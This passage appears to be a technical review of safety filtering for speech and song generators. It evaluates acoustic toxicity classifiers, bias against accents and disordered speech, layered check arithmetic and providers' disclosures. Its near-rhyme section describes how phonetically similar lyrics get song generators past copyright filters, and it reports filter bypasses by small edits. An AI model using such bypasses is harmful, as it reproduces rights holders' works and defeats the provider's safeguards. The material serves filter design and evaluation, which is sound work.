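| GPT-4o Audio | 49% | 10% | 54.3 |

The false alarm rates are calculated from the published balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on toxic and harmless clips. The F1 scores are nearly equal, but ToxiAlert caught many more toxic clips and flagged over a third of the harmless ones.

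This test can't show whether ToxiAlert can detect toxic delivery, because the toxicity in DeToxy-B is mostly in the words. The test also isn't fully independent. After the researchers removed collections that were no longer openly available, the remaining clips came from Common Voice, IEMOCAP, LJ Speech, MELD and VCTK. ToxiAlert-Bench draws on all five, so the classifier may have been trained on some of the same speakers.

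### AudioGuard

ToxiAlert uses one network for both words and delivery, while Kang and colleagues' AudioGuard divides the work between two branches that can run in parallel.

The sound branch, SoundGuard, checks a clip for the voices of more than 6,000 public figures, a child's voice, and harmful sounds such as gunfire, crashes and cries of distress, and scores each cue from 0 to 1. It doesn't score contempt or menace, so detecting a threatening tone requires another tool. The content branch transcribes the clip with Whisper and gives the transcript to a language model that scores 15 kinds of risk, including fraud, harassment and misinformation.

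A policy rule joins the scores. It applies only if every sound cue and every content risk that it names reaches a threshold:

s(k) ≥ τ(k) for every sound cue k in the rule, and c(l) ≥ τ(l) for every content risk l in the rule

Here s and c are the scores and τ is the threshold. Suppose a service blocks misinformation in a public figure's voice and sets both thresholds at 0.5. A clip falsely announcing that a bridge is closed scores 0.8 for the voice and 0.6 for misinformation, so the service blocks it. If an unknown voice reads the same sentence and scores 0.1 for the voice, this rule doesn't apply. A moderator can see which scores caused a block, and the service can change the rule without retraining either branch.

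The disadvantage is that the rule misses a clip if either branch fails to recognise it. If each branch recognised 90% of the relevant clips and their errors were independent, the rule would catch only 81%. Accuracy also depends heavily on the thresholds. On AudioSafetyBench, the researchers' own test set, average accuracy was 0.866 with both thresholds at 0.5, but 0.358 at 0.1 and 0.404 at 0.9.

Kang and colleagues compared AudioGuard with general audio models on three parts of AudioSafetyBench and four other test sets, including AdvWave, which Kang and Li had helped create. They counted an answer as correct only if it was right about both sound and content, but for clips without speech they scored only the sound.

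| Test set | AudioGuard | Gemini 3 | GPT-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSafetyBench, speech | 0.832 | 0.357 | 0.289 |
| AudioSafetyBench, non-speech sounds | 0.876 | 0.749 | 0.720 |
| AudioSafetyBench, ElevenLabs clips | 0.890 | 0.732 | 0.400 |
| Average of the four other sets | 0.876 | 0.836 | 0.823 |
| Average of all seven | 0.871 | 0.740 | 0.672 |

AudioGuard's overall lead over Gemini 3 is 0.131, with an average lead of 0.25 on AudioSafetyBench and only 0.04 on the other four sets. AudioGuard still had the highest score on each of those four, which is good evidence that the design works, but a provider shouldn't expect an improvement of 13 percentage points on its own traffic.

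Much of the gap on speech comes from the joint measure. The general models had to name the celebrity, or answer "Child" or "Unknown Speaker", in an exact format. If Gemini 3 recognised misinformation but didn't name the speaker, it could still score zero for the clip. On content alone, it scored 0.934 on the speech clips, practically the same as AudioGuard's 0.936. Its joint score was 0.357, identical to its score for sound alone. All five general models had matching joint and sound-only scores on both the speech and ElevenLabs clips, so the comparison there is effectively a test of speaker naming.

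SoundGuard has a list of names and was trained for this task, while the general models had only the prompt. That helps a service that needs to detect particular protected voices, but it is weak evidence of which system better understands harmful speech. A model that declines to identify people by voice for privacy reasons would also score badly.

Some of the published figures conflict. On the ElevenLabs clips, AudioGuard's joint score is 0.890, but its sound score is 0.790. If the joint score requires both parts to be right, it can't be higher than the score for either part. The non-speech results for Gemini 3 also differ between tables (0.749 and 0.573), although both should depend only on sound. The lead remains despite these discrepancies, but its exact size is doubtful.

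The benchmark also leaves out difficult borderline cases, because Kang and colleagues kept only the clips on which all three reviewers agreed. When Bell and colleagues relabelled MuTox, the annotators initially agreed unanimously on just 66% of the clips, and a live service has to handle clips like the rest as well.

AudioGuard took 1.42 seconds per clip, compared with 3.25 for Gemini 3 and 2.54 for GPT-Audio. The researchers ran AudioGuard on a local graphics processor and reached the two commercial models over the internet, so the difference partly reflects network delay and the providers' own systems. Two smaller audio models were faster than AudioGuard but much less accurate.

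Kang and colleagues turned some of the content branch's training text into speech and transcribed it again, which introduced realistic ASR mistakes. This raised average content accuracy from 0.917 to 0.948, removing more than a third of the errors. A provider with its own speech engine can easily produce such training data, using the same ASR system that its filter uses.

### Sound against transcripts on real traffic

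Neither benchmark shows how often sound matters in ordinary use. *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention*, a study of video and live-streaming moderation, comes closer because it uses three months of real traffic. Its researchers, most of them at TikTok, tested about 45,500 samples against rules on sexual content and about 117,400 against rules on violence. At least three people labelled each sample. The scores below are PR-AUC, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

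| Input | Sexual content | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| ASR transcript | 0.447 (0.402–0.495) | 0.559 (0.520–0.599) |
| Sound, main model frozen | 0.488 (0.442–0.534) | 0.562 (0.525–0.602) |
| Sound, whole model trained | 0.554 (0.509–0.599) | 0.580 (0.542–0.619) |

All versions also used the same background information about each video. Sound clearly helped with sexual content once the researchers trained the whole model. For violence, the gain was only 0.021, and the intervals overlapped almost completely.

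This is probably because evidence of sexual content more often lies in delivery and non-speech sounds. But about 60% of the gain came with the extra training, which may also have adapted the model to the platform's rules.

Another experiment in the study suggests that training on questions about sounds and their meaning prepares a model for acoustic checks better than training mainly on transcription. The researchers compared two training mixtures with the same total budget. The model trained mainly on transcription had an error rate of 20% on a multilingual transcription test, while the model trained on more questions about sounds and their meaning had an error rate of 30%. But the second model did better at moderation, scoring 0.565 against 0.459 for sexual content and 0.580 against 0.517 for violence. Transcription accuracy may therefore be a poor basis for choosing an audio model for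 moderation.

These results most strongly support an acoustic check for speech generators that allow expressive or sexual delivery, cloned voices or sound effects. For a generator that reads business documents in a few fixed voices, the check may catch very little that the text filter misses.

### Voices that sound threatening

Accent, as well as tone, can affect how threatening speech sounds. For *Accent Evaluation and the Perception of Spoken Threats* (2015), Tompkinson played listeners direct and indirect threats in three accents. They rated the threats in a London Cockney accent as significantly more threatening than those in a Northern Irish accent or Received Pronunciation, the accent traditionally associated with educated speakers in England. A classifier trained on such ratings could learn to treat Cockney as a sign of danger.

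Pitch may cause a similar problem. Tompkinson, Mileva and colleagues (2023), in *Perception of threat and intent to harm*, found relatively little agreement among listeners about which voices sounded threatening, but a trend for them to judge lower-pitched voices, particularly men's, as more threatening. Averaging listeners' ratings may therefore hide their disagreement and keep the prejudice they share.

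Research on text shows how large such a bias can be. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) tested emotion classifiers on tweets in African American Vernacular English, using labels from African American annotators who know the dialect. SpanEmo, a popular model, wrongly detected anger in 60% of cases, compared with 25% for General American English. The tweets contain no sound, so these rates don't transfer to voices, but they show that developers can't assume an emotion label means the same thing for every group.

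Disability can also change the cues that emotion classifiers use. In *Design, construction and evaluation of emotional multimodal pathological speech database* (2023), Zhu, Duan and colleagues recorded 39 people with dysarthria, a condition that weakens control of the speech muscles, and 29 people without it. Automatic recognition of four emotional states was 78% accurate for speakers without dysarthria and 60% for those with it. *DementiaBank-Emotion* (2026) found that people with Alzheimer's disease often laughed to save face when they had difficulty with words. A classifier trained on healthy speakers could misclassify that laughter as joy, or as mockery if it is designed to detect contempt.

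The same problem can arise with cloned voices, although these studies concern human speakers and many voices in a speech generator are synthetic. Someone who is losing their speech to illness may clone their voice from recordings made after the illness began to affect it, and the filter would then assess that affected speech whenever they use the clone. *CO-VADA* (2025), which proposes a way to reduce bias in emotion recognition, reviews evidence that speech systems also work less well for children, elderly people and speakers with some regional accents.

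Identity checks can penalise people whose voices happen to resemble a public figure's. Suppose an ordinary voice has a one in 100,000 chance of matching any particular public figure by mistake. With 6,000 people on the list and independent errors, about 6% of ordinary voices would match at least one of them. A provider that only wants to protect a few hundred people should use a shorter list.

For tone, a provider could have every voice read the same harmless script neutrally and record each voice's menace score. The filter would then measure how far a new clip's score is from that voice's usual score, so a deep voice or an unfamiliar accent would no longer count against the speaker by itself. This requires a neutral sample, and a few seconds of someone's voice may not provide one if they were upset when they recorded it. It also doesn't help an actor who deliberately reads a villain's lines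 with menace, because the filter would need context showing that the clip is part of a story.

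## Near-rhymes and copied songs

A song generator can copy a melody while singing words that no text filter would block. Suno, a commercial service, and YuE, an open model, turn lyrics and usually a short style description into a full recording with a singer and instruments. The lyrics work like the script for a TTS engine, but the generator also has to supply a tune, which sometimes comes from its training data. Suno rejects lyrics it recognises as copyrighted, but near-rhymes can get past such a filter. This is the best-measured case of a sound pattern defeating a text filter, although the experiments are small.

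### How lyrics can bring back a tune

"Sprinkle, sprinkle, little jar" has as many syllables as "Twinkle, twinkle, little star", with the stress in the same places, so it fits the same seven notes.

A generator may learn to associate a pattern like this with a tune. During training it receives lyrics together with recordings and learns to predict the sound from the words. If a famous song appears many times in the training data, the generator can learn which melody goes with that song's sequence of syllables, as well as how songs set words to music in general. Roh, Novack and colleagues (2025) call this phonetic memorisation in *Bob's Confetti*. On their account, rhyme, stress and syllable count become tied to the melody, so different words that sound much the same can lead the generator to reproduce the melody.

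A respelling such as "layk" hides a word from the text filter, but the listener still hears the original word. With a near-rhyme such as "sprinkle", the singer sings the word as written. The song copies the tune, which was never in the text, so a filter that allowed the prompt would also allow a perfect transcript of the finished song.

### What Suno reproduced

Roh and colleagues gave Suno three kinds of lyrics: versions of well-known lyrics that kept the sound of the words, paraphrases that kept the meaning but not the sound, and random words. GPT-4o's audio model then compared each generated song with the original recording and scored their similarity, given here on a scale from 0 to 1.

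| Lyrics | Melody | Rhythm | Harmony | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound kept | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Meaning kept | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Random words | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

The averages fall in the order that phonetic memorisation predicts. But the average for paraphrases is low largely because of their rhythm score, which was below that of random words. Their melody score of 0.60 suggests that meaning, or a few words kept from the original lyrics, may also help to reproduce a tune. The comparison groups are small, with eight songs generated from paraphrases and six from random words.

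The 0.91 looks less typical beside the results for individual songs. In this table, the second column shows how similar the altered lyrics sound to the originals, and the other two columns compare the music.

| Song | Lyrics | Melody | Rhythm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GENTLEMAN | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| HUMBLE | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Gangnam Style | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| APT | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Can't Help Falling in Love | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
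| DNA | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| DOPE | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| We Will Rock You | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Lose Yourself | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Let It Be | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Espresso | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.51 |

These 11 songs have a mean melody score of 0.74 and a mean of 0.76 across melody, rhythm and harmony, so the 0.91 must come from a narrower selection. Three of the songs scored below the paraphrases' average on melody, but the paraphrases covered only four songs, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

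The Korean songs scored well, but some of their lyrics had barely changed. On Sentence-BERT, a model that compares the meaning of texts, the altered lyrics of "Gangnam Style" scored 0.998 out of 1 for similarity to the original, and those of "DOPE" scored 0.954. These figures are rough because that version of Sentence-BERT was trained mainly on English. Still, the lyrics in these two tests were probably close to the originals, and a text filter that matched lyrics despite small differences might have caught them.

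There is also some doubt about the judge. Roh and colleagues checked that GPT-4o could tell songs apart. It gave 65 to 92 points out of 100 when it compared a generated song with its own original, and 12 to 30 when it compared songs that had nothing to do with each other. That is reassuring, but it doesn't establish that a listener would hear a score of 0.9 as a copy. A separate piece of software for recognising cover versions gave "Can't Help Falling in Love" and "Let It Be" the same score, 0.49, although GPT-4o had put their melodies at 0.86 and 0.45. (The paper is also inconsistent about whether a high or a low score on this measure means a closer match.)

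In the listening study, 15 people rated songs that YuE had generated from either the exact original lyrics or paraphrases, on a scale from 1 to 5. With exact lyrics, the median rating was about 3.7 for Mandarin songs and 2.9 for English ones. With paraphrases, the medians were between 1.6 and 1.8. The study confirms that YuE copies more when it gets the original words, but it does not show how much the sound alone contributes, because no one rated songs made from sound-preserving lyrics.

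Even exact lyrics don't guarantee that a model will copy the song. YuE scored only 0.40 on melody when given the original words of "Lose Yourself" and a style description that didn't suit the song.

Roh and colleagues argue that filters for toxic language and personal data have the same weakness, but they didn't test any. The analogy holds for homophones, since the listener hears the forbidden word. It is weaker for near-rhymes, because a sentence that sounds similar to a threat usually isn't one. A song generator can supply the missing melody if it memorized it, but a speech engine reading a near-rhyme aloud adds nothing comparable.

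They also found that Veo 3, Google's video generator, produced scenes resembling the original music videos when given only altered lyrics. Some of this could come from genre, since a rapper in a hoodie on a dark street would probably suit any rap lyric. If the effect is real, a video filter would have to check the images as well as the text.

The Suno results come from models that the company is withdrawing. *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Suno launched version 6 on 9 September 2026 and will retire all its earlier models, as agreed in a settlement with Warner Music. Different training data could change which songs the model reproduces, so the old models' scores are a poor guide to the new one.

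### Evidence from inside the generators

If lyrics can make a generator reproduce a particular song, its internal representations should contain some trace of that song. Roh and colleagues looked for one in YuE by averaging the input token embeddings for each set of lyrics and comparing the averages for original and altered versions. The mean similarity across 13 songs was 0.90, compared with 0.71 using Sentence-BERT. They concluded that YuE represents sound and rhythm more than meaning.

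The evidence does not fully support this conclusion. The paper reports no such figure for paraphrases or random lyrics, so a similarity of 0.90 may be normal for any two songs. The comparison also uses numbers taken from the point where text enters YuE, before the model processes it, and averaging them discards word order. The altered lyrics kept many of the originals' short common words, which would raise the similarity regardless of what YuE had learned about sound.

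Vohra, Kyirong and colleagues (2026) ran a larger study with better controls, *Ghost in the Encoder*. They took the lyrics of 2,000 popular songs, 20 by each of 100 artists, disguised any mention of the artist's own name, and gave them to the open song generator ACE-Step 1.5. They recorded the model's internal numbers and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify the artist from them. They always tested the probe on songs it hadn't trained on.

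| Source of the numbers | Correct artist |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 1.0% |
| Counts of the words in the lyrics | 8.5% |
| Text as it enters the lyric encoder | 15.3% |
| Output of the lyric encoder | 34.4% |
| Generated audio | 10.9% |
| Original recordings, for comparison | 44.9% |

ACE-Step's lyric encoder, which turns the lyrics into a form the audio part can use, evidently adds information about the artist that simple word counts don't capture. Genre explains some of the result, since a probe could classify lyrics into five genres with 76% accuracy. But among 20 artists of the same genre, where guessing gives 5%, accuracy in identifying the artist still ranged from 34% for country to 59% for hip-hop.

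Much of this information is lost or harder to find once the generator has produced audio. The last two figures come from a second model that converts finished recordings into numbers. Another model of this kind identified the artist in only 4.3% of generated songs.

The experiment doesn't show that the artist information causes copying, because Vohra and colleagues didn't change the internal numbers to see whether the music changed. They also didn't test near-rhymes. ACE-Step's developers haven't documented its training songs, so the encoder may have memorised lyrics or learned to recognise a songwriter's style. Testing songs released after the model's training would help distinguish these possibilities, because the model can't have memorised them.

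A filter could at best use a probe as a source of warnings, because at 34% accuracy the probe would misidentify the artist about two times in three. It also requires access to the model's internals, which a provider has for its own generator but a customer usually doesn't.

### Scoring lyrics by their sound

A provider can instead compare the sound of submitted lyrics with the sound of protected ones. Roh and colleagues propose a score with seven parts, each between 0 and 1, and take the mean:

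Φ = (sequence + rhyme + syllables + stress + shared phonemes + pattern + vowel) / 7

The last words of the two nursery lines show how it works. "Star" is [s t aa r] and "jar" is [jh aa r].

| Part | What it compares | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence | Phonemes that match in order, doubled and divided by the total in both words | 4/7 = 0.57 |
| Rhyme | The final phonemes, here [aa r] in both | 1 |
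| Syllables | The number of syllables, here one each | 1 |
| Stress | Which syllables the speaker stresses | 1 |
| Shared phonemes | Phonemes found in both words, divided by those found in either | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| Pattern | The order of consonants and vowels, here CCVC and CVC | 6/7 = 0.86 |
| Vowel | The stressed vowel, here [aa] in both | 1 |

The mean is 0.83. (The paper gives no exact formula for the pattern, so this example reuses the sequence formula.) By the same method, "twinkle" and "sprinkle" score 0.87, and "little" scores 1 against itself. A line's score is the average over its words, which is 0.89 here, and a song's score is the average over its lines. The two lines have a word overlap of only 0.2, because they share one of their five different words.

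This score gives much more weight to rhythm than edit distance over phonemes does. Any two words with the same number of syllables and the same stress get 2/7, or 0.29, even if none of their sounds match. That suits songs, but it also means unrelated lyrics never score close to zero. The word-by-word comparison is another weakness, because a line with different word boundaries can sound the same but score lower.

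Roh and colleagues tested the score as a defence on three groups of lyrics, and concluded that the defence failed. The figures are averages.

| Lyrics | Phonetic score | Word overlap | Sentence-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Similar but acceptable | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| Made to keep the sound | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.84 |

The phonetic score separated the three groups clearly, but the filter's second condition failed. Roh and colleagues expected lyrics of the third kind to sound like the original but differ in meaning, so their filter required a high phonetic score and a low similarity of meaning, which they measured by word overlap with a threshold of 0.3. The third group's lyrics kept many of the original words, and one published sample repeats a whole line. The group's overlap was 0.60, so the filter passed the lyrics it was meant to block.

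The obvious fix is to drop the second condition. There is little reason to allow lyrics that sound like a protected song just because their meaning is also similar. The condition is meant to avoid blocking commentary and new songs on a similar theme, but in this test the phonetic score alone was enough to avoid that.

Each group contained only three samples, too few to conclude that the phonetic score works. Plain word overlap also put the groups in the right order, so the test can't show that comparing sounds is better than counting shared words.

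The 11 songs that Suno imitated are a harder test. A threshold of 0.80, halfway between the second and third groups, would have caught six of them. The five it would have missed include "HUMBLE", "APT" and "Can't Help Falling in Love", which are three of the six songs with melody scores of 0.85 or more. A threshold of 0.70 would have caught all 11 and is still above the 0.65 average for acceptable lyrics, but three samples are too few to show how many acceptable lyrics score above 0.70. A provider would need to score thousands of ordinary submissions before choosing a threshold.

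A high phonetic score also doesn't mean the generator will copy the tune. "Let It Be" had a phonetic score of 0.86 and a melody score of 0.45, while "HUMBLE" had 0.73 and 0.90. Across the 11 songs, the phonetic score's correlations with the musical scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.40, and none was statistically significant. With so few songs, a correlation would have to reach about 0.60 to be significant, so a moderate link remains possible. But a prompt check of this kind will block some lyrics, including parodies, that the generator would have set to a new tune.

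Speed shouldn't be an obstacle. Roh and colleagues suggest first looking up short runs of phonemes in an index of protected lyrics, then calculating the full score only for songs with a match.

### Suno's filters in 2026

The most detailed public test of Suno's own filters comes from The Verge. *Suno*, an April 2026 article on the German technology site heise, reports that The Verge could often get past the filters by making small changes to a recording or its lyrics. Suno blocked unchanged lyrics from well-known songs, but some pieces by lesser-known artists reportedly passed without changes, presumably because the filter had nothing to compare them with. Suno also appeared to check material only when a user uploaded it, not when the user exported the finished song, so the result may never have been compared with existing music.

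Users don't always need to disguise a prompt to get a copied song. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued Suno in January 2025 over six songs, including "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5". The Munich Regional Court ruled largely in GEMA's favour on 31 July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, the court found that Suno's model had memorised the works and reproduced them in response to relatively simple prompts.

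The court treated the songs memorised by the model as copies themselves. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores a work in a compressed and slightly inexact form. *KI-Urteil* (2026), from the German music site laut.de, reports that Suno denies copying the works directly but admitted using some of them during development. According to the law firm CMS, Suno must stop using the works without consent, disclose information and pay damages, but the judgment isn't final.

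The case limits how much a filter can help a provider, although it didn't depend on near-rhymes. A filter can prevent an infringing output by blocking a copied song before the user hears it, but it doesn't remove the copy that, on the court's reasoning, already exists in the model. To address that copy, the provider would need different training data, a licence or some way of removing the song from the model.

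A week after the ruling, Interspace Music's *Suno Becomes First to Adopt Musixmatch Sentinel Copyright Tool* (2026) reported that Suno had adopted Sentinel, a detection service from the lyrics company Musixmatch. When Sentinel launched in March, it compared text with Musixmatch's database of lyrics and could find partial matches within milliseconds, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Musixmatch launches ‘Sentinel’ service*. Musixmatch planned to add detection beyond lyrics later. By August, Interspace Music's *Suno Becomes First Customer for Musixmatch’s Sentinel Copyright Detection* said Sentinel also identified compositions and music, so either Musixmatch had extended the service or the description was imprecise.

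It isn't clear whether Suno runs Sentinel on prompts, finished songs or both. Musixmatch's co-president, Rio Caraeff, said platforms need to understand "what is being created and whether copyrighted material is being submitted". "Created" suggests that Sentinel checks outputs, while "submitted" suggests that it checks prompts or uploads. Interspace Music reports that Sentinel can work at any stage of generation, but that doesn't show how Suno has set it up.

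For catching near-rhymes, how Sentinel compares words matters more than whether it checks the prompt or a transcript of the singing. It could miss a near-rhyme in both if it compares spellings, but could catch it in both if it compares sounds. The companies' public statements don't make clear which method it uses, either.

In August, Tate (2026) reported in *Suno is adding audio watermarks so AI-generated songs are more easily identifiable* that Suno is also adding audio watermarks, which are hidden signals that mark a recording as AI-generated. These help a streaming service label the song but don't show whether the tune is a copy.

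### Matching the recording or the tune

Two kinds of software can compare finished audio with existing music. The first, audio fingerprinting, looks for a particular recording and is the method behind the song-recognition app Shazam. The program finds the strongest peaks in the recording's spectrogram and turns pairs of peaks into short codes, each based on two frequencies and the time between them. It then looks up the codes in a database. If many codes from one known recording appear with the same spacing in time, the two recordings match.

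Fingerprinting works well even with background noise, because a match needs only some of the peaks. But a song generator produces a new performance, with a new voice and slightly different timing, so most of the peaks move. Roh and colleagues warn that fingerprinting may therefore miss a close imitation, though they didn't test it on any of their generated songs.

Cover-song matching looks for the composition instead. A simple version records the steps between notes. "Twinkle, twinkle, little star" begins C C G G A A G, which gives the steps 0, +7, 0, +2, 0, −2 in semitones (the smallest step on a piano). Someone who starts on D sings D D A A B B A, which has the same steps. Changing the words doesn't affect the steps either, so "Sprinkle, sprinkle, little jar" would match. Real recordings mix a voice with instruments and vary in tempo, so modern systems use a neural network trained on many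 versions of the same songs to produce similar numbers for versions of one composition.

Pex, which sells such a system, says in *Music identification capabilities* that its melody matching still works when the key, tempo, language or instruments change, or when the lyrics are removed. *Enhanced cover song identification*, another Pex page, describes combining melody matching with phonetic matching. This combination suits the problem well, because a near-rhyme set to the original tune should score highly on both. These are the vendor's own descriptions, and they include no error rates.

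In an independent test, Vohra and colleagues used CLEWS, a version-matching network, to compare each song ACE-Step generated with the 2,000 original recordings. They counted how often the right original ranked among the closest matches.

| Original appears in the | Lyrics only | Lyrics and an automatic style description | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 2.2% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| Top 100 | 13.1% | 21.0% | 5.0% |

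Both results are well above chance, but most songs were not recognisable as covers, even though ACE-Step had the real lyrics of popular songs. CLEWS may have missed some real copies. Still, wholesale copying looks much less common from the table than from Suno's scores for a few famous songs.

Adding the style description, which ACE-Step's own language model wrote from the lyrics, made the song easier to recognise but the artist slightly harder to identify. Vohra and colleagues also noticed, in informal listening, that these songs were closer to the originals in structure but often had the wrong kind of voice. A filter that detects famous singers' voices could therefore miss a copied composition, and a cover matcher could miss a new song that imitates a singer's voice.

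A large database of songs makes false matches likely, as does a long list of public figures' voices. Musixmatch has access to more than 15 million works through its publishing deals. If a matcher compared each new song with that many works and reported a false match once in every billion comparisons, it would wrongly flag about 1.5% of original songs. A service that received 100,000 original songs a day would wrongly flag about 1,500. Requiring a long match reduces false flags but lets through songs that copy only a chorus.

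The filter should also allow some correct matches. The alphabet song has the same tune as "Twinkle, twinkle, little star", so a good cover matcher will report one as a version of the other, but nobody owns the tune. The database needs to record who holds any rights to each work and which uses they have licensed, or the filter will block permitted uses like this one.

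## Combining the checks in a live service

A lyrics check can run before the generator starts, but a cover-song matcher needs the finished recording. A service that combines checks has to decide how long users wait and what to do when only one check flags a problem. Some providers publish how they handle the wait, but they publish much less about how often their checks are wrong.

### What providers disclose

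In August 2026, Speechify, which sells synthetic voices to software developers, announced in its *API* notes that it now screened text before synthesis and always decided before sending any audio. The original version of its *Content Policy* repeated that guarantee, but a later version drops it. Screening now runs alongside synthesis, probably so that audio starts sooner. About half a second of speech, enough for one or two words, can play before the result arrives. If the result is a refusal, the stream stops. For two compressed audio formats, Opus and AAC, the service still waits for the result before sending audio.

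Speechify's policy describes a prompt check and mentions screening only the input text, not the resulting sound. In October, Speechify (2026) began accepting custom pronunciations on its recommended model, and it isn't clear whether the screening takes them into account.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes checks on both words and voice. OpenAI ran its text classifier on transcripts of what the user and the model said, and blocked the output for certain high-severity categories. A separate classifier compared the model's voice with the approved preset while the model was speaking, because in testing the model had occasionally imitated the user. If the voice didn't match, the system ended the conversation.

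GPT-Live took over ChatGPT's voice mode in July 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes checks on its inputs and outputs "as the conversation unfolds". The system can steer or interrupt a reply, play a spoken safety message, show support resources as text or, in higher-risk cases, end the call. The card doesn't specify whether the output checks use a transcript, the sound or both, and it gives no error rates for them. Red teamers tested the model with the system-level safeguards off, so their findings don't measure how well these checks work.

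Developers who build on OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 can shape its tone and pace through the system prompt, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Live-1 in the API*. But the classifier in OpenAI's *Moderation* guide classifies text and images, not audio, so a developer who relies on it can't check the tone they asked for. OpenAI may also run its own checks on that traffic.

ElevenLabs' *Safety* page lists AI classifiers, human reviewers and a block on cloning celebrities and other high-risk voices. The company admits that its safeguards sometimes block good users and miss malicious ones, but doesn't say whether the classifiers act before, during or after synthesis. WellSaid, another voice company, stops flagged text at the moment of rendering and alerts a moderation team, and the user's account stays frozen while the team investigates.

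Google Cloud's *Moderate text* describes a tool that scores a document for categories such as insults and profanity, and Microsoft documents a filter for text that a language model streams to a user. A developer could use either one to check text before sending it to a speech engine. Both tools work on written text, so they don't show how Google or Microsoft check their own synthetic voices.

### Three checks on a million requests

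This example uses invented numbers to show how several checks interact. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and blocks a clip if any of its three checks flags it. Suppose also that the checks' errors are independent, so a miss by one doesn't make a miss by another more likely. The last two columns count only clips that the checks in the rows above let through.

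| Check | Share of harmful clips it catches | False-alarm rate | Harmful clips blocked | Harmless clips blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 60% | 0.5% | 600 | 4,995 |
| Transcript | 80% | 0.5% | 320 | 4,970 |
| Acoustic | 70% | 1% | 56 | 9,890 |
| All three | 97.6% | 2% | 976 | 19,855 |

Only 24 of the 1,000 harmful clips pass all three checks (1,000 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.3), but the service also blocks about 19,900 harmless ones, so under 5% of its blocks are correct. Each check lets through at least 99% of harmless clips, but harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate blocks far more harmless clips than harmful ones.

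The acoustic check looks worst in this example because it blocks about 177 harmless clips for each additional harmful clip it catches. Removing it would halve the false alarms but let 80 harmful clips pass instead of 24. These figures slightly understate its value, because the example assumes that all three checks target the same harms, and only the acoustic check can catch a harmful tone.

The same arithmetic applies to OpenAI's voice classifier, which caught every meaningful deviation in the company's tests, with a precision of 0.96 in English. Precision depends on the mix of clips in the test. If half of the test conversations contained a real deviation, a precision of 0.96 would mean false alarms in about 4% of the normal ones. At that false alarm rate, if one live conversation in 1,000 contained a deviation, only about 2% of the cut-offs would be correct. OpenAI says real deviations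 are rare and acknowledges that the system disconnects more conversations than necessary when people aren't speaking English.

Independence is the most doubtful assumption. If the prompt check and the transcript check use the same text classifier, they share its mistakes, and the transcript check might catch only 20% of the 400 clips that the prompt check missed. That leaves 320, and after the acoustic check 96 harmful clips pass, four times as many as before. (The transcript check can't be catching 80% of all harmful clips in this case. Even if it caught all 600 that the prompt check catches, its total would be 680. A provider that measured the 80% on some other set of clips could easily overlook this.)

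So the checks should fail for different reasons. A provider with time for only one improvement could raise the prompt check from 60% to 70%, which would cut the 96 misses to 72 if the transcript check still caught 20% of what the prompt check missed. Replacing the transcript check's classifier with one that catches half of what the prompt check misses would cut them to 60, even if the new classifier were no better overall. The two checks could use different training data or different kinds of evidence, for example by pairing a phonetic matcher with a language-model judge.

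Requiring two of the three checks to agree can reduce false alarms. If the checks' errors are independent, the service would block 788 harmful clips and only about 124 harmless ones, so 86% of its blocks would be correct. But if both text checks flag the same crime novels, the number of harmless clips blocked rises to about 5,000. Voting also loses the benefit of having different checks, because it lets through threats that only the acoustic check can detect. AudioGuard's rule, which requires both a sound cue and a content risk, makes a similar trade-off.

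Agreement between checks is more useful for choosing a response. The service could block a clip when two checks flag it and send it to a human reviewer when only one does. In this example, reviewers would get about 19,900 clips per million requests, 188 of them harmful. At a minute each, reviewing them would take more than 330 hours, so most services would have to raise their thresholds or review only the highest-scoring clips.

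### What the order changes

If any one check can block a clip, the order of the checks affects how much computing the service uses and how long users wait, but not which clips get through.

The prompt check should run first because it is the only one that can finish before there is anything to hear. This is a better argument than the usual one, which is that the service avoids synthesizing scripts it will refuse. In the example, that saves very little synthesis, because the prompt check stops 5,595 requests out of a million, or about 0.6%.

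Checks that run in parallel take only as long as the slowest one, instead of the sum of their times. If the prompt check takes 0.1 seconds, transcription and its text check take 0.3, and the acoustic check takes 1.4 (about what AudioGuard needed per clip), running them in sequence adds 1.8 seconds to the synthesis time. Running the last two in parallel reduces this to 1.5. Speechify's newer design also runs the prompt check during synthesis, which wastes little computing because refusals are presumably rare. It stores each screening result for 24 hours, so if a customer resubmits refused text in that time, the refusal arrives before any audio.

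A service doesn't have to run every check on every request. It could limit the acoustic check to cloned voices, sound effects and requests with style instructions. If those made up a fifth of the traffic, the acoustic check's false alarms would fall from 9,890 to about 2,000, assuming they are spread evenly. But the service would then miss a menacing delivery that a standard voice produced without a style instruction.

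### Speech that starts before the check ends

Streaming means sending the start of the audio while the engine is still making the rest. The listener may hear half a sentence before any person or filter can check how it ends. The service can hold the audio back until it has checked everything, check it in chunks, or play it immediately and cut it off if a check flags a problem.

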